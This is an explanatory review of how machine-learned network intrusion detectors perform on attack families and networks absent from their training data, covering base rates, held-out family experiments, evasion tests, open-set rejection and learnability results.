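# How learned intrusion detection and privacy systems handle novel attacks, and what symbolic background knowledge adds

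## How learned detectors work and what makes an attack new to them

An intrusion detection system is a device or program that monitors a computer or network for unauthorised use. Host-based systems monitor a single machine, and network-based systems monitor the traffic between machines. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea to a technical report by James P. Anderson. Anderson reasoned that an intruder using someone else's account would show up in the machine's audit records, for example by working at odd hours or reading far more data than the owner ever did.

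For years people wrote and updated the patterns and thresholds by hand. Most researchers now prefer machine learning, in which a program learns its criteria from examples. Security teams have been slower to switch. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a review of 89 public datasets, reports that only a fraction of real monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

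A detector that learns from past examples can miss attacks invented later. Software that protects personal data can fail in the same way, for instance when a filter that learned to find names and account numbers in one kind of document is used on another. One popular remedy is to add symbolic background knowledge, meaning facts, rules or constraints that somebody has written down explicitly, rather than patterns held in a model's weights. To judge this remedy, we need to know what a detector does without it.

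### Flows, and three ways to judge them

Many learned network detectors work from flows, not the content of the traffic. A flow is a statistical summary of the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection.

The flow records in CIC-IDS2017, a widely used public benchmark covering five days of traffic, are typical. Each record begins with identifiers (the two addresses, the two ports and a timestamp), followed by measurements such as the connection's duration, the number of packets sent each way, their sizes, the gaps between them, and their TCP flags (the markers that open, close or reset a connection). Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, deleted the identifiers before training, leaving 82 numbers per flow, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising which machine launched the attacks. Other datasets range from ten or fifteen numbers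 per flow to more than a hundred, and Goldschmidt and Chudá note that the field has never agreed on a standard set.

These numbers limit what any detector can find. A malicious web request of ordinary length that gets an ordinary response can leave a flow record much like that of a harmless request.

A signature-based detector compares traffic, usually including its content, with patterns of known attacks. One such pattern is the text "../../etc/passwd" in a web request, which an attacker uses to try to get outside the web server's folder and read the machine's list of users. If the text appears, the detector raises an alert, and the analyst can see exactly why. An attacker who writes the same path in another encoding will get past a rule that looks for the literal text. The rule's author can widen the pattern, but Axelsson points out that a more general pattern also matches more innocent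 traffic.

A supervised detector learns from flows labeled benign or attack. Suppose the training data include password guessing against SSH, a remote login service. Guessing produces hundreds of short, similarly sized connections to the same port, and the learning algorithm finds a combination of duration, packet count and packet size that separates them from real logins. The model then scores each later flow, and an engineer sets the threshold above which the system raises an alert. The detection rate is the share of attack inputs that raise an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that do.

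Zaro set the threshold so that 1% of benign validation flows exceeded it. At that threshold, four different models each caught at least 99.9% of attacks of the kinds they had trained on. This figure somewhat overstates their performance, as Zaro acknowledges, because near-identical flows from the same attack session appeared in both the training and the test data.

An anomaly-based detector learns from benign traffic only and raises an alert on whatever departs from it. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the numbers describing each flow through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. Because it is trained only on benign flows, it tends to reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly, and the size of the reconstruction error serves as the score. Suppose an office computer that normally sends out a few megabytes a day sends forty gigabytes one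 night. The detector will flag this whether a thief is copying the customer database or the IT department has installed a new backup program, because the score measures only how unusual the traffic is.

This design is appealing because it trains on no attacks, so all attacks are equally new to it. But it can detect an attack only if the attack produces unusual values in the features that the flow record contains.

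### What counts as new

An attack is novel to a detector if the data the detector learned from contained no attacks of that kind. A flooding attack that network engineers have known about for decades is therefore novel to a model whose training data included no flooding attacks.

The breadth of a "kind" also matters. An attack family is a broad type of attack, such as port scanning, in which the attacker tries a machine's ports one after another to see which respond. A variant is one way of carrying out that type of attack, such as a very slow scan. If a detector has seen fast scans and catches slow ones, it has handled a new variant, but this is little evidence of how it would do if it had never seen a scan at all. Researchers are careless about this distinction. "Zero-day" properly refers to attacks that exploit a flaw defenders don't yet know of, but Zaro complains that researchers use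 it for artificial samples they have produced from known attacks, and even for known attacks in disguise. Zaro uses the term only for whole families missing from training.

New attacks are one form of distribution shift, the general term for departures from the training data. Standard machine learning assumes that future data will come from the same source, with the same statistics, as the training data. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain that network traffic is prone to breaking this assumption because people connect new devices, install new applications and go home at night, and no two networks have the same users or layout. Benign traffic can therefore be new as well. Specialists call it data drift when the inputs change but keep their meaning, and concept drift when the meaning changes, so that behaviour that was harmless last year, or is harmless on another network, may now indicate an attack.

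This can show up within a week. One of Zaro's experiments trained models on the earlier part of each type of traffic and tested them on the later part, all from the same network and the same week. The false-positive rate was between 1.4% and 1.6%, instead of the 1% that the threshold was supposed to guarantee. On a million benign flows a day, the difference would mean four to six thousand extra false alerts.

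Unlike new software on a network, intruders try to get past the detector and can adapt to it. Evasion means changing an attack so that a detector misses it while the attack still works. The need to keep the attack working limits what intruders can change. They control what their own machines send and when, but not how the victim's machine replies, so they can pad their packets or slow down but cannot freely rewrite the whole flow record. Within those limits, they can keep trying until something works. A detector's average performance on attacks that nobody adapted to it is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against intruders who do adapt.

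### The closed-world assumption

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators had shown so little interest in learned anomaly detectors despite years of research. In an influential answer, they argued that this was partly because machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble past examples than things that do not.

A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and new spam mostly resembles old spam. The filter therefore has to decide which of two known classes a message belongs to. A detector meant to find novel attacks has examples of just one class, normal traffic, and must treat anything unlike them as suspect. This works only if the examples cover every kind of normal traffic, which they never do on a real network.

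A supervised detector relies on the closed-world assumption, which is that every input it meets in use belongs to a class seen in training. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes a case where this assumption fails. Dietterich's team at Oregon State University built a vision system to identify insects from freshwater streams and trained it on images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. It did well on test images. The team then considered that a net dragged through a real stream also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and other species of bug. Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one per insect group, with nothing left over, so the system would label every twig as an insect.

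A detector with two classes, benign and attack, divides its input space between them. It labels a flow from a new attack family as benign or attack depending on which training examples the flow resembles.

The natural fix is to let the system abstain when its confidence is low. When Dietterich's group tried this, at the setting where the two kinds of error were equally common, the system labeled more than 20% of the familiar insects as novel and more than 20% of the novel objects as familiar insects. The group also put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier to screen out strange inputs, and tested it on images of letters, with A and B as the familiar classes and the other letters as novel. This worked better than relying on confidence, but the detector had to reject half of the As and Bs to let fewer than 5% of the novel letters through.

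Sommer and Paxson described what these tools are good at, which does not rule out detecting new attacks. A new attack will sometimes resemble an old one closely enough for the detector to classify it as an attack, but nobody can count on that.

### Known and unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. In a known unknown, the classifier has low confidence, so its owners can see that the case is doubtful. In an unknown unknown, the classifier is confident but wrong, and its owners can't tell from the score that there is a problem.

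One example is a classifier that finds web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. Even if the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer who checks pages at random will read about 20,000 before finding a hateful one that it passed as harmless. Reviewers therefore tend to concentrate on the pages where the classifier is least certain. This finds many errors, but it steers reviewers away from the ones the classifier made with confidence.

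Attenberg and colleagues paid people online to find pages that a classifier would get wrong, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. In the hate-speech task, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% when reviewers checked a sample spread evenly over the confidence scores. These percentages measure how efficient the search was, not how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. More importantly, in about a quarter of the errors that the paid searchers found, the classifier had rated an offensive page as harmless with complete confidence. The errors also had enough in common for a second model to learn from them, which suggests that the classifier had missed whole types of page rather than isolated cases.

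The owner of a network may never learn about a quiet theft of data that a detector missed. Nobody complains about a missed hateful page either, whereas a bank eventually learns about missed card fraud because a customer complains.

Dietterich uses the same two terms with a different emphasis. His known unknowns are uncertainties that a system's model of the world includes and can reason about, and his unknown unknowns are aspects of the world that the model leaves out. When the two usages are combined, an unknown unknown is an input of a kind the designers did not anticipate, which the system handles wrongly but with confidence. A known unknown is a gap the designers are aware of, so they can watch for it or have the system abstain. The twigs were unknown unknowns until somebody at Oregon State thought about the nets. They then became known unknowns, but they were still a problem, as the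 20% error rates show.

### Why most alerts are false

Making a detector more sensitive can help it catch new attacks, but it also tends to raise more false alarms. Axelsson showed in 1999 that because intrusions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false.

Consider a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. Give it a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 76%, which is about what the best of Zaro's four models averaged on attack families it had never seen. The detector raises 76 true alerts. It also raises an alert on 1% of the 999,900 benign flows, which makes about 10,000 false ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any particular alert is real:

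P(attack | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.76) / (0.0001 × 0.76 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0075

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts comes from a real attack. This surprises people because they focus on the 1% and the 76% and forget how rare attacks are. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

A better detection rate would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. Catching all 100 malicious flows would raise it only from 0.75% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth, with detection still at 76%, would raise it to about 7%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could give a false alert on only about one benign flow in 13,000.

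Axelsson's example was a small office that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, about 2% would be real, and he expected that people would then ignore the alarms. He doubted that even hand-written rules could reach the lower false-alarm rate while catching at least half of the attacks.

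These inputs are assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledged. An attack often consists of many flows, and an analyst can handle a group of related alerts together. Grouping leaves fewer items to review, but it does not change the ratio of false alerts to real ones much unless false alerts cluster far more than real ones do.

The calculation also explains why benchmark scores look so much better than field experience. Zaro's test sets contained 40,000 benign flows and roughly 14,600 attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector would raise about 400 false alerts and more than 14,000 true ones, so about 97% of its alerts would be real. On the network with 100 malicious flows in a million, only about 1% of alerts from the same detector would be real, even with the same error rates. Any claim that added knowledge improves detection should therefore include the false-positive rate at which the improvement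 was measured.

### Writing the knowledge down

Researchers add symbolic knowledge to detectors in a few standard forms. A specification states how a protocol, program or device should behave. The TCP specification, for example, requires two machines to complete a three-step handshake before they exchange data, so data sent without a handshake violates it, regardless of who sent the data or why. A logical rule has the form "if A then B", such as "if an account is active on a server, then somebody must have logged in to it". An ontology defines the kinds of thing in a field and the relations that can hold between them. It might state that ransomware is a kind of malware and that malware uses techniques. A knowledge graph uses such a vocabulary to store particular facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "this malware uses this technique". Many security knowledge graphs draw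 on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used.

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Bizzarri, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI for network intrusion detection systems*, sort the systems they survey into logic-based ones, which make inferences from rules, and graph-based ones, which represent how parts of the traffic relate to each other. Sorting them by where the knowledge enters the system is at least as useful.

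Background knowledge can be added through the detector's inputs. An expert who knows how an attack works can decide what the detector should measure, or a program can look up each address in a knowledge graph and add what it finds to the flow record.

It can enter during training. A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, and the designers can add a second term for broken rules:

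total loss = prediction loss + λ × rule-violation loss

The weight λ sets how much the rules count. Suppose the rule is that every password-guessing flow is an attack, and the network gives a flow 0.9 for "password guessing" but only 0.2 for "attack". One common scheme scores the truth of the rule as 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3, which leaves a violation of 0.7 for training to reduce. The rule influences the network's weights during training, but the finished network can still break it on a flow unlike any it was trained on.

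Symbolic background knowledge can be applied to a network's outputs, with a separate component checking them against rules. These rules are easy to change because the network doesn't need retraining, but their usefulness depends on which outputs they check. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for networks of household and industrial devices in which a knowledge graph checks the anomalies flagged by a learned detector and filters out the benign ones. This could be valuable because even a low error rate on benign traffic can produce many false alerts. But a component that checks only flagged traffic cannot recover an attack that the detector missed.

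Finally, designers who lack real examples of an attack can generate artificial ones and use what they know to keep them plausible. Piplai and colleagues have proposed using a security knowledge graph to do this.

Hakim and colleagues reviewed 103 publications, of which they count 77 as truly neurosymbolic and the rest as baselines for comparison. They argue that conventional systems suffer from "inadequate conceptual grounding leading to brittleness against novel attacks". A neural network matches patterns quickly but doesn't represent the security principles behind them, while a purely symbolic system reasons consistently but handles noisy data poorly. They argue that a system combining the two should generalise reliably to new threats, explain its decisions, and let an analyst use general principles to direct it towards a new threat without extensive retraining. Bizzarri and colleagues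 also say that data-driven detectors struggle with unknown threats, and they report significant improvements from combining the two approaches.

The hope is reasonable, but Hakim and colleagues offer thin support for the part about novelty. They rate six systems for grounding and related qualities and observe that the higher-rated ones tend to be more robust, but they state that the ratings are their own judgement. To argue that such systems adapt to new threats, they cite a 53% success rate on zero-day vulnerabilities. That figure comes from programs that break into systems, not from detectors, and one of the two papers they cite for it describes a system that they class as not neurosymbolic.

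Dietterich thought that AI systems fail mainly because they contain a model of almost nothing, and he counted adding knowledge among the ways to prepare them for unknown unknowns. He also warned that any added knowledge may be wrong, and that inference can then spread the error. In security, it also matters when people wrote the knowledge down and which attacks they had in mind. The TCP specification does not describe attacks, so a future attack can still violate it. Some knowledge graphs, however, describe techniques that attackers have already used. If researchers remove an attack family from the training data but leave its description in such a graph, the attack is new to the neural network but not to the system as a whole.

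## Detectors tested on an attack family they never saw

The most direct way to find out how a detector handles a new kind of attack is a held-out family test. The experimenter removes every example of one attack family from the training data, trains the detector on the rest, and measures how much of the missing family it catches, then repeats this for each family. The network, measuring tools and benign traffic stay the same, so a large drop in detection suggests that leaving the family out of training caused it.

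Zaro tested detectors on held-out attack families from CIC-IDS2017, originally only to check whether slightly altered copies of known attacks behaved like new attacks and could stand in for them. They did not, as detectors that caught nearly all of the altered copies often missed most of a held-out family. This mismatch became the subject of the paper.

### Holding out one family at a time

Zaro started from a version of the dataset in which other researchers had corrected many errors, then deleted about 385,000 duplicates from its 2.1 million flows. Six attack families had enough flows left to test: denial of service (DoS), in which an attacker overwhelms a server; distributed denial of service (DDoS), which does this from many machines; port scanning; password guessing; botnet traffic, in which infected machines communicate with whoever controls them; and attacks on web applications. The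 families range in size from 171,634 flows for DoS to 104 for web attacks.

Two of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, combine decision trees, which classify flows through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the duration above two seconds?" The random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data and averages their outputs. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other two are small neural networks. The 1D-CNN detects patterns among neighbouring numbers in the flow record, and the FT-Transformer relates each measurement to the others.

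For each held-out family, Zaro trained the detectors on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each of the other five families. The target false-positive rate was again 1%. Zaro ran each experiment five times with different random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting state.

The table gives the average detection rates for families that were missing from training, compared with at least 99.9% for known attacks.

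| Held-out family | Test flows | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
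| Average | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

DDoS is the only family that every model caught. Zaro suggests that this is because DDoS floods resemble the DoS floods that were still in the training data. A detector that mistook DDoS for DoS would still raise an alert. The resemblance did not help the neural networks when DoS was held out and DDoS stayed in training. They missed about 96% of the DoS flows.

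The averages give 32 web attacks the same weight as 5,000 DDoS flows, which may understate the detectors' performance. If we keep only the four largest families, the random forest still averages 76.0%, XGBoost rises to 53.0%, and both neural networks stay below 29%.

The differences between seeds are more worrying. The random forest averaged 48.1% on port scanning, but it caught 81% to 85% of the scans with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. Whether a detector catches a new family can therefore depend on which flows end up in its training sample, and a security team that trains a detector only once can't tell whether it got a lucky sample.

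### Small changes to known attacks

The results for the altered copies were very different. Zaro changed only the 42 measurements that an attacker can at least partly control, and a typical one could roughly double. Several search programs then looked for changes that would bring an attack's score below the threshold. Some used a neural network's internal workings to choose the direction of change, while others tried changes one at a time and kept those that lowered the score. Even against the most successful search, the random forest and XGBoost caught 99.7% of the attacks, the FT-Transformer 94.6% and the 1D-CNN 90.9%. Most of the altered records were arithmetically inconsistent, but forcing them to be consistent made little difference.

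Depending on the model, these figures are 24 to 72 percentage points too high as estimates of performance on new attack families.

To see why, suppose each flow is a point on a graph, with packets per second on the horizontal axis and average packet size on the vertical axis. Benign flows form a cloud in the middle, and flooding attacks form a cloud at the far right. A simple detector might draw a vertical line between the two clouds and label everything to the right of it as an attack. Changing a flood slightly moves its point only a short distance, so the point nearly always stays to the right of the line.

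A new attack family can fall anywhere on the sheet. A slow port scan, which sends one tiny packet every few minutes, would be at the bottom left, well inside the region the detector labels benign. If the detector's confidence grows with distance from the line, it will be even more confident that the scan is benign than it is for ordinary traffic. This error is an unknown unknown, and no amount of testing near the floods would reveal it.

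Zaro also blended pairs of attacks from different families, which in the picture gives points between two attack clouds. The detectors caught 70.6% to 94.8% of these blends, again far more than most detectors caught from a real unseen family. Tests that use artificial "zero-day" attacks, made by altering or mixing known ones, can therefore overstate how well a detector handles new families.

Scores on the altered copies also don't reliably show which detector is better. The random forest and XGBoost tied at 99.7% on them, but the random forest caught almost twice as much of the held-out families.

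### Good summary scores and missed attacks

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, which summarises its performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign flow, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is the level expected from guessing.

Zaro tested an autoencoder and an isolation forest, two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a flow as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The autoencoder's average AUROC was 0.90 and the isolation forest's was 0.88, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught only 4.6% and 10.5% of attacks, respectively.

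A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every attack at a low false-positive rate. If every flow of a new attack scores higher than 95% of benign flows but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate lies within that top 5%, above all the attack flows, so the detector catches none of them. The autoencoder came close to this on DDoS, with an AUROC of 0.959 and a detection rate of 0.6%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the attacks would produce tens of thousands of false alerts daily on a network with a million benign flows a day.

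Attacks are hard to catch at this threshold because they have to look stranger than 99% of benign flows, many of which are odd themselves. On average, detectors trained on other attack families did better than those trained on no attacks. Port scans were an exception. The isolation forest, which was trained without attacks, caught 61% of them, more than any other detector.

Supervised detectors can have the same problem. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans and caught a tenth of them.

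In a more extreme case, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*) trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 traffic from Monday to Thursday and then replayed Friday's 703,000 flows in order. Friday's attacks included a DDoS flood unlike the earlier DoS attacks. During the flood, the detectors caught at most 0.5% of the attack flows in any time window, even though the AUROC reached 0.96 in some windows. Choosing a new threshold from the training data did not help, because the new attacks scored below that threshold too.

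In another experiment, Bouke and colleagues held out botnet traffic and infiltration, in which an attacker works from a machine already compromised inside the network. They trained a random forest and LightGBM, which also uses decision trees but builds them in sequence, and tested both on 182,177 benign flows and 159 flows from the two held-out families. The detectors caught none of the 159, yet their weighted F1 score, a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alerts, stayed above 0.97. The test contained so many benign flows that a program that never raised an alert would have scored about 0.999.

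All but two of the 159 flows came from the botnet, so this result provides almost no evidence about infiltration. It also conflicts with the random forest's 94% on botnet traffic in Zaro's experiment. This may be partly because most of the detectors in the later test ran at false-positive rates of around 0.1%, far stricter than 1%. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of them raised false alerts on 4% to 5% of benign flows and still caught nothing. The two experiments also used differently prepared data and different training settings, and neither paper shows which of these differences matters. On this evidence, a random forest can't be relied on to catch new botnets.

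The detectors with the higher false-positive rates used measurements that Bouke and colleagues had based on background knowledge. Automated attack tools tend to send packets of similar sizes at regular intervals, while people's traffic is more varied, so the measurements estimate how much each flow varies. The idea is sensible, but it did not help with this botnet.

### Rejecting flows that fit no known class

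Dietterich's insect classifier had trouble rejecting inputs that fit no known class, a problem called open-set recognition. Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave it an influential formal treatment in 2013. They used the term "open space" for the region far from any training example, and proposed penalizing a learner for assigning too much of this region to a known class. The vertical line in the picture above does badly by this standard because it assigns everything to its left to benign traffic, although the benign cloud covers only a small part of that area.

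Zaro tried a simple form of rejection. The two tree-based detectors classified each flow as benign or as one of the five known attack families. They raised an alert if the predicted class was an attack family, or if it was benign but with low confidence. XGBoost's average on held-out families rose from 40.2% to 52.7%, while the random forest's fell from 76.2% to 67.0%. Neither model caught more than about 27% of the port scans.

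At the chosen threshold, this method caught exactly as many attacks as a simpler rule that raises an alert whenever the estimated probability of "benign" is too low, so the option to reject added nothing to the detector's existing score. Rejection can't help when the detector gives an attack a high probability of being benign, which is where help is most needed. Stronger open-set methods might do better.

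### Other data, other results

Zaro repeated the main experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a second dataset with the same six families, using three of the models and three seeds. The averages on held-out families were 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN. All three still caught at least 99.9% of known attacks.

Results for individual attack families differed more between the two datasets than the averages did. XGBoost caught 4.2% of unseen password guessing in the first dataset and 100% in the second. A list of attack families that learned detectors can handle when new would therefore be misleading, because the same family can be easy or nearly impossible to detect, depending on how the attackers carried it out and what other traffic was in the data.

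These results call for some caution because they come from a single-author preprint and both datasets contain simulated testbed traffic, not traffic from a working organisation. The neural networks were small and trained only briefly, so larger ones might do better. An AI assistant helped write and run the code under Zaro's direction, but the code and the results for each seed are public, so others can check them.

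Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*. They held out each of nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15, a public dataset from an Australian testbed. A neural network caught 85.5% of the unseen attacks on average and a random forest 80.7%, with false-positive rates of roughly half a percent or lower. They concluded that such detectors can protect organisations against most zero-day attacks "to a significant extent".

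The models in this experiment were ordinary supervised detectors, tested on an attack family left out of their training and given no description of it. The title refers to zero-shot learning, in which a model normally does receive a description of the missing class, so that it could recognise a zebra from the words "striped horse".

The detectors did far worse than average on fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with random or malformed input to find a flaw. When Sarhan and colleagues left fuzzing out of the training data, the neural network caught 20.1% of it and the random forest 14.8%. They then repeated the test with flow records that a different tool had made from the same captured traffic, using a different set of measurements. Detection of fuzzing rose to 76.2% for the neural network and 51.3% for the random forest, but the random forest's detection of another class, exploits,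 fell from 94.4% to 59.3%. The attacks and the network were the same in both tests, so how well a detector catches an unfamiliar attack depends partly on which measurements the flow records contain.

These detectors may have done so much better than Zaro's neural networks because the classes in their dataset overlap more. The dataset has separate labels for exploits, backdoors, shellcode and worms, but a single intrusion could involve several of them. Holding out one label may therefore leave very similar attacks in the training data, much as DoS remained when Zaro held out DDoS.

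Another possible explanation is a quirk of the testbed. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, which limits how many routers it can pass through. Bouke and colleagues found that this value alone separates attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989. A detector that relied on it could catch an unseen class without having learned anything about attacks. Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps before training, but that would not remove the time-to-live value.

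To explain which classes are hard to catch, Sarhan and colleagues measured how far the values in the training data would have to move to match those in the test data for each held-out class. The average distance was around 0.2 for most classes but about 0.5 for fuzzing. This fits the failure on fuzzing, but exploits were just as distant and both models still caught at least 90% of them. The neural network also caught 96% of the most distant class. Another weakness is that the measure compares whole datasets, so holding out a large class will tend to produce a larger distance than holding out a small one.

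Even hand-written signatures catch some attacks they were not written for, though not many. Sarhan and colleagues describe a 2014 test in which Hannes Holm launched 183 such attacks against Snort, a widely used signature-based detector. Snort caught 17% of them.

### Why a detector needs an assumption about new attacks

A better learning algorithm may not solve the problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses when an algorithm trained only on known classes can learn to recognise inputs from unknown ones. In ordinary supervised learning, suitable algorithms are guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error as they see more examples, whatever the source of the data. The paper proves that no guarantee this general is possible for unknown classes.

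The simplest obstacle is overlap. Return to the sheet of paper, and suppose that one patch of it contains 10% of benign flows and, unknown to anybody, 50% of the flows of a new attack, thoroughly mixed together. The detector can sort every flow outside the patch correctly. Let α be the share of all traffic that is malicious. If the detector accepts the patch as benign, it misses half of the attacks, for an overall error of 0.5α. If it flags the patch, it raises false alerts on a tenth of benign traffic, for an error of 0.1(1 − α). So

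lowest possible error = min(0.5α, 0.1(1 − α))

Flagging the patch is better than accepting it only when attacks make up more than a sixth of traffic. The learner has no basis for choosing, because its training data contain only benign flows, from which it can't learn α or even that the patch contains any attacks.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold if learning is to be possible when α is unknown:

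lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on known classes + α × lowest error on unknown classes

In the example, both terms on the right are zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on benign flows and one that flags everything makes none on attacks. The left side is above zero whenever the traffic contains both benign flows and attacks, because no single detector can avoid both kinds of error. The condition therefore fails, and learning is impossible. The malicious web requests with ordinary-looking flow records show that overlap is a realistic concern in intrusion detection.

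In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that similar impossibility results hold when detectors are measured by AUROC instead, and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that even if benign traffic and attacks never overlap, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. A training set is a finite collection of points. Benign traffic might fill the whole area around those points, or it might occupy only a huge number of separate spots, with attacks in the gaps between them. The same training points fit both cases. A detector that treats the gaps as benign will miss the attacks in the second case, while one that treats them as attacks will raise an alert on nearly every new benign flow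 in the first. Collecting more examples doesn't show which case is true, because there could always be more spots than examples.

The same paper also shows that a detector can catch every attack if all attacks lie more than some fixed distance τ from all benign traffic. The detector accepts any flow within τ of a benign training example and flags everything else. Its false alerts become rarer as the examples come to cover the benign area, but nobody can say in advance how many examples this will take unless there is also a known limit on how widely benign traffic is spread. Other assumptions also work, such as a limit on how abruptly the density of benign traffic can change from one point to the next.

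These worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm with a guarantee against every possible attack, but a detector can still catch many of the attacks it meets, as the random forest did. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have convenient properties.

Still, τ can't be estimated from the benign training flows, because it depends on attacks for which there are no examples. It also depends on what the flow record measures, since the distance between two flows changes with the measurements used. Someone has to assume a value, with or without a good reason, and an attacker who imitates normal traffic closely enough can make that assumption false.

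## Detectors moved to a network they were not trained on

In the held-out family tests, the attacks were new, but the benign traffic still came from machines in the training data. A company that installs a ready-made detector often has the opposite problem, because its attackers may use well-known tools but its devices, services and users are not in the training data.

A detector trained on an office network may learn to recognise password guessing by its many short, similar connections. In a factory, a controller may check its sensors every second and produce much the same pattern all day, so the detector would raise alerts on normal traffic. Attacks can also look different on a new network. A flood that brings down a small server may barely slow a large one, and the flow record includes the server's replies. Goldschmidt and Chudá therefore expect an attack with identical settings to leave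 different traces on different networks.

### Three industrial networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested four detectors for the industrial Internet of Things, the connected sensors and controllers in factories and utilities. These devices have little memory, so each model was only 5 to 8 kilobytes. The models were a decision tree, a plain neural network (MLP), a convolutional one (1D-CNN) and a recurrent one (LSTM), which reads its inputs in sequence.

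All four models were trained on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with fourteen kinds of attack. The researchers then ran them, without retraining, on Gotham 2025, which has traffic from 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from a testbed for industrial control systems. Different tools had recorded the three datasets, so the models could use only the features all three shared: the protocol, a rough category for each port, and four TCP flags. Even these did not fully match. WUSTL has no flags, so the researchers filled in zeros. Its records also describe whole flows, while the other two datasets record single packets.

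On test data from the training network, every model caught 95% of attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of benign records. The table shows results on the other two networks, with attacks at their natural share of each dataset (10.6% of records in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL). The percentages of benign records flagged are calculated from the published precision, detection rates and attack shares.

| Model | Gotham: attacks flagged | Gotham: benign flagged | WUSTL: attacks flagged | WUSTL: benign flagged |
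|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 98% | 99% |
| MLP | 58% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| 1D-CNN | 46% | 39% | 73% | 98% |
| LSTM | 61% | 34% | 67% | 99% |

On Gotham, the decision tree did no better than chance. On WUSTL, it detected 98% of attacks but also flagged nearly all benign traffic. The three neural networks flagged benign WUSTL traffic at a higher rate than attacks, so they did worse than chance.

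The paper measures performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The four models had an F1 of about 0.97 on the network they were trained on, 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham, and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL. A program that always raised an alert would have a detection rate of 1 and a precision equal to the share of attacks in the data, which gives an F1 of 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL. None of the models beat that program on WUSTL.

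Hakim, Uddin and Anich also report that the choice of test sample can reverse which network looks harder. Every model scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham in samples they describe as balanced between attacks and benign traffic, but their published figures imply that attacks made up about 37% of the WUSTL sample and only 10% of the Gotham sample. WUSTL looked easier because its sample contained more attacks, which raises F1 even if the detector is no better. A detector that always raised an alert would have scored 0.54 on the WUSTL sample, just above the best model's 0.53.

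### Did the models rely on port numbers?

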